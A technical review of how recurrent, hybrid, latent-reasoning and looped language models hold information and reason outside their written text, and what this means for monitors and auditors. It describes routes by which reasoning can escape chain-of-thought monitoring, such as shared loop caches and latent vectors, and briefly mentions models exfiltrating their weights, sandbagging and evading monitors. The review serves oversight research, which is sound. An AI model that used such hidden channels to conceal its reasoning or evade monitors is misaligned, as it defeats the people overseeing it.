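Hybrid models can also use their attention layers to look up earlier tokens without going through the recurrent state. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested how much three hybrids, RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6, depend on attention to find a fact hidden in prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. With every attention head switched off, accuracy fell to 0% in all three models, and repeating the text and the question did not help. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports a similar reliance on attention in a hybrid made from a small Llama model. The hybrid had 20 attention heads and 492 state-space heads, and only 5 of the state-space heads were comparable to the attention heads in importance for retrieval.

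Michalak and Abreu's experiment can't establish their conclusion that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Switching off attention changes the input to every later layer, and it lowered Jamba's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 42 points. The recurrent layers may have held the fact in a form the damaged model could not use.

In *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) in effect ran the opposite test. They kept the attention cache intact and rebuilt the recurrent state from a sample of recent layer inputs, so distant tokens no longer wrote to it directly. With 128 inputs sampled from roughly the last 2,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B kept 100% of its normal score on question answering and 99.7% on a set of synthetic long-text tasks. OLMo-Hybrid-7B needed 512 inputs to keep 95.9% and 91.4%, respectively. Its worst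 result was 81.7%, on following a chain of variable assignments through 128,000 tokens.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *FrontierReplay*, wrote their own version of this method and found a larger loss in a different Qwen model, Qwen3.5-9B, whose accuracy at variable tracking fell by 13–17% on texts of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. A hybrid's recurrent state therefore holds some distant information that the model uses. But these models do most of their work almost as well without that information, so a monitor that reads only the recurrent state would miss much of what a hybrid can still look up.

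### Why a bounded state cannot copy arbitrarily long text

Jelassi and colleagues prove a limit on what any model with a fixed-size state can copy. Suppose the model reads a random string and then has to write it out. After reading, its output depends only on its state, so each state can lead to only one output string. A model with |S| possible states can therefore copy at most |S| different strings. An alphabet of D tokens gives Dᴸ strings of length L, so the model must fail on at least a fraction 1 − |S|/Dᴸ of them.

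For example, a three-bit state has 8 possible values, but there are 32 five-letter strings of A and B, so the model can copy at most 8 of them and fails on at least 75%. More training or more computation per token cannot raise this limit, because the proof holds for any weights and any update time.

This limit is very high for real models. Mamba-1 2.8B's state has enough raw space for more than five million tokens. But when Jelassi and colleagues asked pretrained Mamba models to copy ordinary text with the words shuffled, even the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, never copied a 300-token string correctly. The models did better on unshuffled text, which is easier to compress, but the largest Mamba still did worse than the smallest Pythia transformer tested, which has 410 million parameters.

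They found the same gap in a more practical task, in which the models read a list of names and phone numbers and then had to give one person's number. When the list had 70 or more entries, the 410-million-parameter Pythia outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. The Mamba models were generally slightly better than Pythia models of the same size at predicting ordinary text, so general language ability doesn't explain the difference.

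The order of the input also matters. Jelassi and colleagues trained small models to find a short sequence in a string and output what followed it. When the sequence came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the sequence came first, Mamba generalised perfectly, since it could keep the sequence and ignore everything that did not match. *Retrievit* (2026) found in synthetic tests that hybrids did better than both pure designs at this kind of lookup, while transformers remained best at retrieving a token by its position.

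### Which tokens Mamba loses

Copying tests measure what a model can reproduce, but its state may hold information that the model can't reproduce. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to reconstruct text directly from the state. They ran passages of 4 to 256 tokens through pretrained Mamba-1 models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and kept the final state, including the buffers of recent inputs. They then trained a second Mamba, the decoder, to reproduce the passage starting from that state. The first model's weights stayed fixed, so it could not learn to store text in a form that was easier to decode.

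Each reconstruction's score measures how much its wording overlaps with the original, with 100 being a perfect match. For the 130-million-parameter model, the score fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Raw capacity can't explain this drop, because a 256-token passage takes about 4,000 bits to store and this model's recurrent arrays have room for about 9.4 million bits at 16 bits per number.

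Hossain and colleagues also calculated an omission rate for each kind of token. If a number appears four times in the original and three times in the reconstruction, its omission rate is 25%. In news text, numbers had the highest rate of any part of speech, and organisations had the highest rate of any type of name.

| Omission rate in 256-token news passages | Mamba 130M | Mamba 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
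| Numbers | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| Organisation names | 35.8% | 12.3% |

Scores were also low on other unusual text. At 256 tokens, the smallest model scored 41.6 on mathematics problems, compared with 69.7 on ordinary web text. It scored 59.7 on tweets in African American Vernacular English and 65.3 on matching tweets in Standard American English. It scored 0.5 on random sequences of numbers. Hossain and colleagues suggest that rarity in the training data is part of the cause. In a sample of that data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner (a word such as "the") appeared about 16,000 times.

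The decoder can make the state seem to hold less or more than it does. It may fail to extract something the state contains, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. It is also a language model, so it can guess a common word like "the" from the surrounding words even if the state has lost it. Some of the gap between numbers and common words may therefore reflect how easy each is to guess. The decoder could not guess the random numbers from context, but they were also unlike most of its training text.

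The paper is inconsistent about where in a passage the losses fall. According to its text, Mamba forgets tokens at the beginning up to six times as often as those at the end, but according to the plot's caption, later positions have more errors. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) supports the text. It calculates each token's influence from Mamba's update equations and finds a strong bias towards recent tokens.

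### Why retrieval fails when there is enough room

If a model knows in advance which phone number it will need, it only has to remember ten digits, or about 33 bits. Mamba models still do much worse than transformers at recalling the number. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) looked for the cause in two Mamba-2 models: NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model and Codestral Mamba, Mistral's 7.3-billion-parameter coding model.

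Each prompt contained a person's name, then a phone book, and then a request for that person's number. In a second version of the prompt, the word "target" came just before that person's entry. Both versions required the model to remember the same ten digits, but the extra word more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phone books.

Yarden and colleagues then checked whether the information was missing from the state or the model had failed to read it. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 possible professions and trained a probe on each layer's state, which has 1,048,576 numbers, to predict the target person's profession. The probes did consistently better when the prompt contained the flag, so the state recorded the profession less clearly when the flag was absent.

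The cause was the step size Δ, which controls how strongly a token writes to the state and how much of the old state survives. Yarden and colleagues ran both versions of a prompt and copied the Δ values for the ten target digits from the flagged run into the unflagged one, which raised accuracy almost to the flagged level. Copying the unflagged values into the flagged run lowered accuracy to the unflagged level. Multiplying the Δ values for those digits by a large enough constant made the model almost perfect, and shrinking them made it fail almost every time. These results show that the state had room for the number, but they don't provide a practical fix, because the researchers had to know which digits mattered.

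The model seems to identify the right entry too late. Each layer calculates Δ only from the current token's vector at that layer, which in the early layers contains little about a name that appeared hundreds of tokens before. With the flag, a probe could distinguish target digits from others within one or two layers. Without it, the probe's accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten layers, and the Δ values took several more layers to reflect the difference. Correcting Δ helped most in the early and middle layers, some of which had processed the digits before their Δ values reflected which digits to keep.

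In some layers, the residual stream already marked an entry as relevant, but the state update for it was still much like the update for other entries. A monitor that reads only the state could therefore miss information marked as important elsewhere in the model. The evidence comes from two Mamba-2 models on an artificial task. Yarden and colleagues expect Mamba-3 to behave similarly, but the available Mamba-3 models were too small to test this.

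### What a monitor should save

The state contains what the model has retained, which may be much less than it has read. Suppose an agent reads an account number at token 500, uses it in a transfer at token 600 and continues until token 5,000. By then the state may contain no trace of the number, so an investigator who examined only the final state could wrongly conclude that the agent never saw it. Hossain and colleagues' decoder lost numbers and organisation names most often, and investigators often need to find these details. Some content does last. Wang and Reid could still use a lens to read earlier words of a list from the state.

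When a monitor reads the state also matters, because a recurrent layer overwrites its state at every token, whereas a full KV cache only adds entries. *Marconi* (2024), which describes a system for reusing states on servers, notes that software cannot roll a state back to an earlier point.

Keeping a complete history of the state therefore takes a lot of storage. At 16 bits per number, one copy of Mamba-2 2.7B's state takes about 84 MB, so saving a copy after each of 2,000 tokens takes about 168 GB. Pythia-2.8B's whole cache for the same text takes about 655 MB.

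| What is saved for 2,000 tokens | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The text, at 16 bits per token | 4 KB |
| One Mamba-2 2.7B state | 84 MB |
| A Mamba-2 2.7B state every 500 tokens | 336 MB |
| Pythia-2.8B's whole cache | 655 MB |
| A Mamba-2 2.7B state after every token | 168 GB |

Saving the text and replaying it through the model takes far less storage than saving every state. By Wang and Wang's measurements, Qwen3.5-9B processes 2,000 tokens in about a tenth of a second on one NVIDIA A800 processor, whereas storing its state after each token would take about 103 GB. But replay requires the complete text, including hidden reasoning and tool results, and it is slow when the state comes late in a very long session. *HiState* (2026) points out that a hybrid model without a suitable saved state must reprocess the whole text even if its attention cache is still available.

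Saving occasional snapshots of the state shortens the replay. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) proposes this for commercial servers, which would store the state at a few positions and recompute the states in between. With a snapshot every 500 tokens, an investigator replays at most 499 tokens to recover any state.

Wang and Wang's software reduces the compute needed for replay by logging the inputs to the recurrent layers and repeating only the state updates, without running attention or the rest of the model. This takes 6 to 37 times less compute per token than a full rerun, depending on the model. The rebuilt states matched the originals bit for bit, partly because the log also records where the first run rounded its numbers. For Qwen3.5-9B, the log takes less than 1% of the space needed to save a copy of the state at every token. The software deletes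 the log after building a snapshot, but an auditor could keep it for sessions that need exact reconstruction.

Snapshots of the state taken at the ends of conversation turns are useful to servers and would also suit an auditor. In Wang and Wang's tests, 79–100% of the text that later requests could reuse ended where an earlier turn had ended. An auditor could use these snapshots to compare the state before and after a user's message or a tool's output. The server soon discards many of them to free memory, so the auditor would have to copy the important ones elsewhere.

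Liu and colleagues' shortcut of rebuilding the state from recent inputs is unsuitable for this purpose because it omits the direct contributions of distant tokens, which an investigator may be looking for. It also changes what the model writes next. In Wang and Wang's tests, only 33% of outputs after such a rebuild were identical to those of the unmodified system, compared with 92% for their own exact method.

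A monitor that must act during a conversation can read the current state as the model runs, without storing it. For later investigation, saved text is usually enough, but snapshots of the state are worth saving before high-stakes actions or when the text might be incomplete. If replaying the saved text produces a state that differs from the snapshot by more than rounding error, then the text, the weights or the software does not match the original run.

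## How latent-reasoning and looped models compute without writing text

Latent-reasoning and looped models feed results from later layers back into earlier ones, so they can work on a result again without writing it out first. This saves tokens or lets a small model do the work of a larger one. A Mamba layer instead passes its recurrent state to the same layer at the next token, so the state never carries a result back to an earlier layer.

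### Three directions of feedback

Recurrent state passes from one token to the next within a single layer. A latent thought is an output of the network's final layer that becomes the input to the next step. A looped transformer runs its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token.

| Route | What the model carries | Size | Does it appear as text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the text, within a layer (Mamba) | A recurrent state in each layer | Fixed | No |
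| From top to bottom at the next step (latent thoughts) | The top layer's vector | Fixed for each thought, but each one adds entries to the KV cache | Not in Coconut; in some later designs a written token accompanies each vector |
| Through the same layers again (looping) | One vector per token position | Fixed from loop to loop, but the cache usually grows with the number of loops | Only the result of the last loop, as a token |

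Raschka compares looping to making a model deeper, except that the extra layers reuse the weights of the existing ones.

### Coconut: replacing written steps in stages

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut. In latent mode, the model feeds its top-layer vector back in as the next input instead of converting it to a token. In GPT-2 small, this passes 768 numbers back to the input rather than one of 50,257 tokens. Hao and colleagues argue that the vector can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written token commits the model to one.

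Nobody has examples of correct latent thoughts to train on, so the training starts from written reasoning and removes it in stages. Suppose the written solution to a problem has three lines: 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24. The model first learns to write all three. In the next stage, one latent thought replaces the first line, and the model learns to write the other two lines and the answer. By the last stage, three latent thoughts have replaced all three lines and the model writes only the answer. (The method can also use several thoughts per line.)

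At every stage, training scores the model only on the remaining text. Training adjusts each latent thought only to make the later text more likely, not to encode the line it replaced, so the thought need not match any step a person would have written.

Training is also slow because each thought depends on the one before it, so a problem with n latent thoughts takes n + 1 sequential passes through the network.

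A special token right after the question switches the trained model into latent mode, and another switches it back. To decide when to switch back, Hao and colleagues tried both a small classifier and a fixed number of thoughts. The two worked about equally well, so they mostly used the fixed number. With a fixed number, the model takes as many unwritten steps on an easy question as on a hard one, so an observer can't infer difficulty from the step count.

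ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path of up to six steps through a network of related concepts. On these puzzles, GPT-2 trained on written reasoning often invented links or headed for the wrong target. GPT-2 trained with Coconut was more accurate, and its accuracy rose as latent thoughts replaced more of the written steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with about 44% for written reasoning.

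### CODI: learning from written reasoning in one stage

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, attribute that gap to the stages, because errors from a badly learned stage carry over into the next. Their method trains one model on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, the model learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. In the student task, it produces six latent thoughts and then the answer.

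A single position connects the two tasks: the token just before the answer, which is the colon in "The answer is:". In the teacher task, the model's vectors at the colon reflect all the written steps before it. Training measures how far the student's vectors at the colon differ from the teacher's, in every layer, and pulls the student's towards the teacher's. The full training objective is

L = αL_teacher + βL_student + γL_distance

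where the first two terms measure errors in the text of each task, the third measures the gap at the colon, and α, β and γ set their relative weights. Shen and colleagues leave the final reasoning step out of the teacher's text. That step contains the answer, so the model could otherwise copy it to the colon without using the earlier reasoning.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
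| Answer only | 19.1% | 30.9% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | not reported |
| CODI | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| Written reasoning | 44.1% | 61.6% |

CODI almost matched written reasoning in GPT-2 but fell 6 points short of it in the larger model. It ran about 2.7 times as fast as a model that wrote its reasoning as bare equations, and 5.9 times as fast as one that wrote full sentences. But these problems take only a few steps, so the results don't show that six vectors could replace the thousands of tokens that current models write on hard problems. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced both methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is still a small model.

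Each latent thought has a fixed size and takes up a new position in the sequence, as a token would. It adds keys and values to the cache in every layer, where later steps can attend to them. In GPT-2 small, a thought of 768 numbers adds 18,432 numbers to the cache, so CODI's six thoughts and their two markers add about 147,000. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) lists this growth as a drawback of Coconut compared with looping through layers, which does not lengthen the sequence. The growth does help a monitor, because the cache still holds the entries for every thought when the answer appears.

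### Huginn: a small core repeated many times

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped transformer called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens. It has only eight layers. The first two turn the tokens into vectors, the middle four form a core that the model repeats, and the last two turn the result into scores for the next token. The core computes

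sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

where R is the four-layer core, e is the output of the first two layers, and sᵢ is the set of working vectors after loop i. The core reads e again on every loop because the process would not be stable if the input entered only at the start. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

Huginn fills its starting vectors s₀ with new random noise each time it generates a token. It is therefore a partial exception to the replay test, since an auditor would need the random seed as well as the text to rebuild the numbers exactly. The noise seems to matter little in practice. When Geiping and colleagues restarted the loop from several different starting vectors, the vectors for the tokens they examined settled into the same patterns.

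During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, so users can choose how many to run. On GSM8K, where the model also wrote out its reasoning, it solved none of the problems with one loop and 34.8% with 32. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, the model came close to its best score with only eight loops.

Geiping and colleagues also trained the same architecture with a single pass through the core. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 1.8% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 9.0% for the looped version. The looped version used far more computation per token, so this comparison shows that looping can use extra computation to improve results, but not that it reduces the computation needed. Looping does save parameters, but training Huginn took roughly as much computation as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters.

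The number of loops can also vary from token to token. In one test, the model stopped looping once another loop barely changed its prediction. It averaged 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Logging the loop count for each token gives a rough measure of how much unwritten computation went into it.

### Ouro: looping the whole network

The Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeat their entire stack of layers. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. Both run four loops, so a token passes through 96 layers in the smaller model and 192 in the larger. Zhu and colleagues trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as were used to train Huginn. They started with eight loops but cut the number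 to four when training became unstable.

After each loop, a small gate gives a probability of stopping. Suppose it gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second. The total probability of having stopped by then is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model would use the output of the second loop. According to Raschka, the released code runs all four loops anyway, then chooses among their outputs.

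| Loops | Ouro 1.4B on MMLU | Ouro 2.6B-Thinking on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 39.0% |

Ouro performed worse when it ran more loops than it had in training, so an operator can't get better results just by raising the number of loops. The AIME scores also come from a version that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on 8.3 million examples, many of which included written reasoning. Looping adds unwritten computation to each token of that reasoning but does not replace it.

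The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model scored 82.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 59.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. On MMLU it scored about 6 points lower than Qwen3. The two models were trained on different data, and Ouro's last pretraining stage included many worked solutions, so the higher MATH-500 score can't be attributed to looping alone.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments with small models give better evidence of what looping adds. They suggest that it helps a model combine facts but not store more of them. Looped and ordinary models of the same size memorised about the same amount, roughly 2 bits per parameter. But looping helped greatly on nested arithmetic with 24 operations, which the models had to solve without writing any steps. Three layers run four times reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 11.0% for three layers run once and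 34.8% for 12 separate layers, which take as much computation as the looped model.

### How a shared cache links loops across tokens

Looping saves parameters but not cache memory. Each loop produces different keys and values, so a standard implementation stores a separate set for each loop. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that memory use and delay then grow with the loop count. The third loop of a new token reads the keys and values from the third loop of each earlier token, as if the loops were distinct layers. A later loop's results can therefore reach an earlier loop of a subsequent token only through a written token.

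Developers can save memory by making the loops share a cache. In Geiping and colleagues' scheme, the cache has k slots per token, and loop i reads and writes slot i mod k (the remainder when i is divided by k). With 16 slots, the 17th loop overwrites what the first loop stored. Even with four slots, Huginn's score on a conversation benchmark did not change significantly. Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only the last loop's entries while Ouro generated its answers, which cut that part of the cache to a quarter of its size. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 78.92% to 78.85%. Keeping only the first loop's entries lowered it to 18.73%.

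The forum post *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that reusing cache slots across loops could let a line of reasoning run for more loops than any single token gets. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token with five slots. On its sixth loop, a token overwrites the entries from its first loop. The next token reads that slot on its own first loop, so it gets results from the previous token's sixth loop. It can work on them for five more loops and pass them on in the same way. Over 100 tokens, one line of reasoning could run through about 500 loops. The written tokens only need to supply the positions, so they could be meaningless filler.

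Ouro's last-loop cache creates the same kind of path, since a new token's first loop reads entries from the fourth loop of earlier tokens. Huginn can optionally create another by starting its loop from the previous token's final vectors instead of from noise. This saves one or two loops on average and in effect turns those vectors into a latent thought.

Korbak and colleagues base part of their case for monitoring written reasoning on the claim that information can flow from later layers back to earlier ones only through that text. According to the post, this is true of ordinary transformers but not of looped models with a shared cache. The post shows that another path exists in these models, but not that any model uses it for long reasoning. Huginn and Ouro were both trained with separate cache entries for each loop, and the researchers turned on sharing only afterwards, so neither model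 had a chance to learn to use the path. A model trained with sharing could learn to use it.

Some looped models keep a separate cache for each loop. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice. Raschka reports that its developers tried sharing the cache between loops, found that the model did worse, and released the version with separate caches. With a closed model, outsiders would need to know how the cache works as well as the number of loops. The post raises this issue about GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra is looped.

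### Full-bandwidth transformers: a vector alongside every token

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps the written tokens and sends a vector back with each one. The input to the next step is

u = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

where h is the previous step's top-layer vector, e is the vector for the token just written, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The old vector supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through. If W_H h is (4, −2) and the token's gate is (0.5, 1), the input is (2, −2). The extra work adds less than 1% to the cost of generating a token.

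This feedback makes training harder because it would force transformers to process a training text one token at a time, when they normally process all positions at once. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running several passes over the whole text. The first is an ordinary pass. In the second, each position receives the top-layer vector that the previous position produced in the first pass. A third pass repeats this with the vectors from the second.

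Extra passes take a lot of compute, so 75% of training uses only one. In a run on 200 billion tokens, another 22% used two passes and 3% used three. The three-pass training kept the model's prediction error flat through 30 steps of feedback. Without it, the model became unstable when the feedback ran for more steps than in training.

The models have 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. The table gives GSM8K scores after instruction tuning. Training the full-bandwidth model took about 1.5 times as much computation as training an ordinary transformer on the same text would.

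| Model | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 400 billion tokens | 68.4% |
| Ordinary transformer, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1% |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback switched off | 68.1% |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on | 70.7% |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on and a second pass over the prompt | 73.1% |

With the feedback off, the model did no better than an ordinary transformer trained on the same number of tokens, so in this comparison the gain comes from the feedback. At its best setting, the model beat the trillion-token transformer on three of four mathematics and coding tests, with about 60% of the training computation. The margins were only a few points, and nobody has reported results for larger models of this design.

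The full-bandwidth model also tended to write shorter reasoning when it had no worked examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that some intermediate work had moved from the text into the vectors. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, perhaps because the tuning examples contained reasoning from ordinary models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes written reasoning harder to monitor, and propose using probes to read the vectors directly.

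An auditor can approximately rebuild the cache without processing the text one token at a time. Three parallel passes over the saved text recovered the keys and values to within about 1.2%, and the rebuilt cache gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. The test covered only four answers, averaging 420 tokens.

Two papers from November 2026 vary the design. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* adds the old vector to the token's vector instead of using a gate. Its model carries forward an ordinary KV cache plus one vector, so a monitor would have little extra to record. *Attention Latent Feedback* also gives each part of the network the previous token's outputs from the same depth and from deeper layers, so the feedback signal is more than one vector per token.

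### Abstract chain of thought: tokens without a given meaning

*Thinking Without Words* (2026) shortens reasoning by adding new abstract tokens to the vocabulary, without feeding any vectors back into the model. Before answering, the model writes a string of these tokens between two markers. At first, written reasoning guides its choice of tokens, and training alternates between generating these strings and updating the model on them. The model eventually learns to generate a string from the question alone.

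An earlier paper, *Token Assorted* (2025), replaced the first part of the written reasoning with discrete latent tokens and left the rest as text. A separately trained model converted the written steps into these tokens. In the paper's main example, two latent tokens stand for 32 tokens of text.

With abstract tokens, every reasoning step is in the transcript. The network treats the new tokens like any others, so replay works as it does for an ordinary transformer. But nobody gave the tokens a meaning, so reading them is like reading Levy and colleagues' add-ten code without knowing the rule. Abstract tokens still have some advantages over latent thoughts for observers, who can count how often each token appears and on which kinds of problem. Each token can also carry only a little information, at most 6 bits if there are 64 to choose from.

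## How much reasoning each architecture can do between readable tokens

How much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning depends on how much the model can work out between readable tokens. Korbak and colleagues argue that an ordinary transformer can't work out a long plan between tokens, so part of the plan has to appear in its text. Mamba, looped models and latent reasoning all allow more reasoning between readable tokens, but how much more varies widely.

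### Why long reasoning should show up in the text

A forward pass is one run through a transformer's layers, which produces one token. Results move only from lower layers to higher ones during the pass, so the model has to write a token and read it back to keep working on them. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe written reasoning as working memory that any sufficiently long chain of steps must use. They are not sure whether the worst harms need such a chain, but they think many of them probably do, for example when a model plans to copy its own weights out of a company's systems unnoticed. They also expect people to be able to read the text, because models learn from human writing to use words as humans do. If all of this holds, a monitor that reads the reasoning will see at least part of a dangerous plan.

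The limit on depth applies only to some architectures. Korbak and colleagues name Coconut and Huginn as designs that might avoid it. Even for ordinary transformers, we can't tell from the limit how hard a task must be before the model needs to write out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to need written reasoning as models get better at reasoning in their activations.

Some harms take very little reasoning. An agent that already has permission to move money can send it to the wrong account with one command. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which grows as people trust AI with more high-stakes work. Subramani, who tested how far OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can reason without writing, guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes at most about three steps of reasoning. Sandbagging that could survive a determined investigation would take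 more.

The text may also be hard to read, or may show only the harmless part of a plan. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can make a model's reasoning less like ordinary English. OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Korbak and colleagues' argument predicts this pattern, but OpenAI could have missed well-hidden reasoning.

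The argument also covers only reasoning that a model has to write down. Models often write out their reasoning when they don't need to, and Korbak and colleagues can't say how many known cases of caught misbehaviour depended on this tendency. A model could lose it without any change to its architecture.

### Measuring depth with circuits

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* compares architectures by circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. Counting layers works poorly because people disagree about what counts as a layer. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations on one or two numbers each, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Adding four numbers takes a depth of two, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two totals. Adding n numbers takes a depth of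 log₂ n, rounded up.

The paper works through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two levels. Each unit in the second takes four levels, one to multiply four numbers by weights, two to add the products and one to replace a negative result with zero. The output takes three more, one to multiply and two to add, so the total depth is 9.

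The depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit of limited size that computes it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah require the circuit's size to be at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without a size limit, a table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow.

To get from depth to opaque serial depth, someone has to decide which points in the computation people can read. If f_u is the function that produces readable point u from earlier readable points, then

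opaque serial depth = the maximum of Depth(f_u) over all readable points u

An ordinary transformer can do only as much serial computation between readable tokens as the depth of one forward pass allows. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does a lot of serial work in total, but it produces a readable token after each pass.

The table gives the paper's bounds for L layers, T tokens and vectors of D numbers. O(·) means that depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor.

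| Architecture | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| General recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Latent chain of K thoughts | O(LK(log T + log D)) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

In a recurrent network with L layers reading T tokens, a path of computation can go up to the next layer or across to the next token, but it can't come back down. This limits it to L steps up and T steps across. A latent thought feeds the top layer's result back into the bottom layer, so the path can climb all L layers again for every thought. If a model can also save unreadable vectors, work on them in a later session and save the results, the path can keep growing for as long as people use the model.

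Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and co-authors calculated these bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models.

| Model | Layers | Bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text. Only four of the 26 layers attend to the whole text, and each contributes 2 log₂ T, so doubling the length adds 8 to the bound.

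The team also released a program that estimates depth from a model's code in seconds, though its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The team takes this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are shallower, but the one they tested also had 20 fewer layers and was measured on a much shorter text.

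### Why Mamba is shallower than a general recurrent network

Mamba updates its state one token at a time, so the bound for recurrent networks seems to apply to it. But its updates are linear, and two linear updates in a row can be replaced by one. For a single number in the state, let a be the survival factor and b the amount that the token writes:

h₁ = a₁h₀ + b₁

h₂ = a₂h₁ + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

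The combined update multiplies the old state by one number and adds another, as each single update does. Suppose the first token halves the state and adds 4, and the second multiplies it by 0.9 and adds 1. Together they multiply the state by 0.45 and add 4.6. If the state starts at 10, the separate updates take it to 9 and then 9.1, and the combined update also gives 4.5 + 4.6 = 9.1.

A circuit can therefore combine 1,024 updates in pairs. The first level leaves 512 updates, the next leaves 256, and after ten levels one update remains, which turns the starting state into the final state. A similar tree gives the states in between. All the survival factors are available at the start because they don't depend on the state.

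Each layer needs the results of the layer below, so a 32-layer model needs about 32 × 10 = 320 of these levels for 1,024 tokens and 32 × 20 = 640 for a million. In a general recurrent network with 32 layers, the longest path has about 1,056 steps for 1,024 tokens and more than a million for a million tokens. Mamba's software usually runs token by token when it generates text, but this doesn't affect the measure, which depends on the function and not on how a program computes it.

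The shortcut fails if the network applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to its state at every token. Two updates then give tanh(a₂ tanh(a₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂), which we can't generally rewrite as a single update of the same form.

### What Mamba's updates cannot track

The update rule that keeps Mamba shallow also limits what it can work out without writing intermediate steps. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) studied state tracking, in which a text describes a series of changes and the model has to work out the final state. One of their examples is a list of swaps among five balls ("swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5"), followed by a question about where ball 5 is. Similar tasks include running a computer program in one's head and following a chess game from a list of the squares each piece left and reached.

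The order of swaps matters. If a coin is under cup 1 and someone swaps cups 1 and 2, then cups 2 and 3, the coin ends up in position 3. In the opposite order, the same swaps leave it in position 2. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor and never moves the contents of one place into another. Over any stretch of text, the factors for each place have the same product in any order. Mamba's state still carries some information about order, since recent writes have faded less than old ones, but not enough to track arbitrarily long shuffles.

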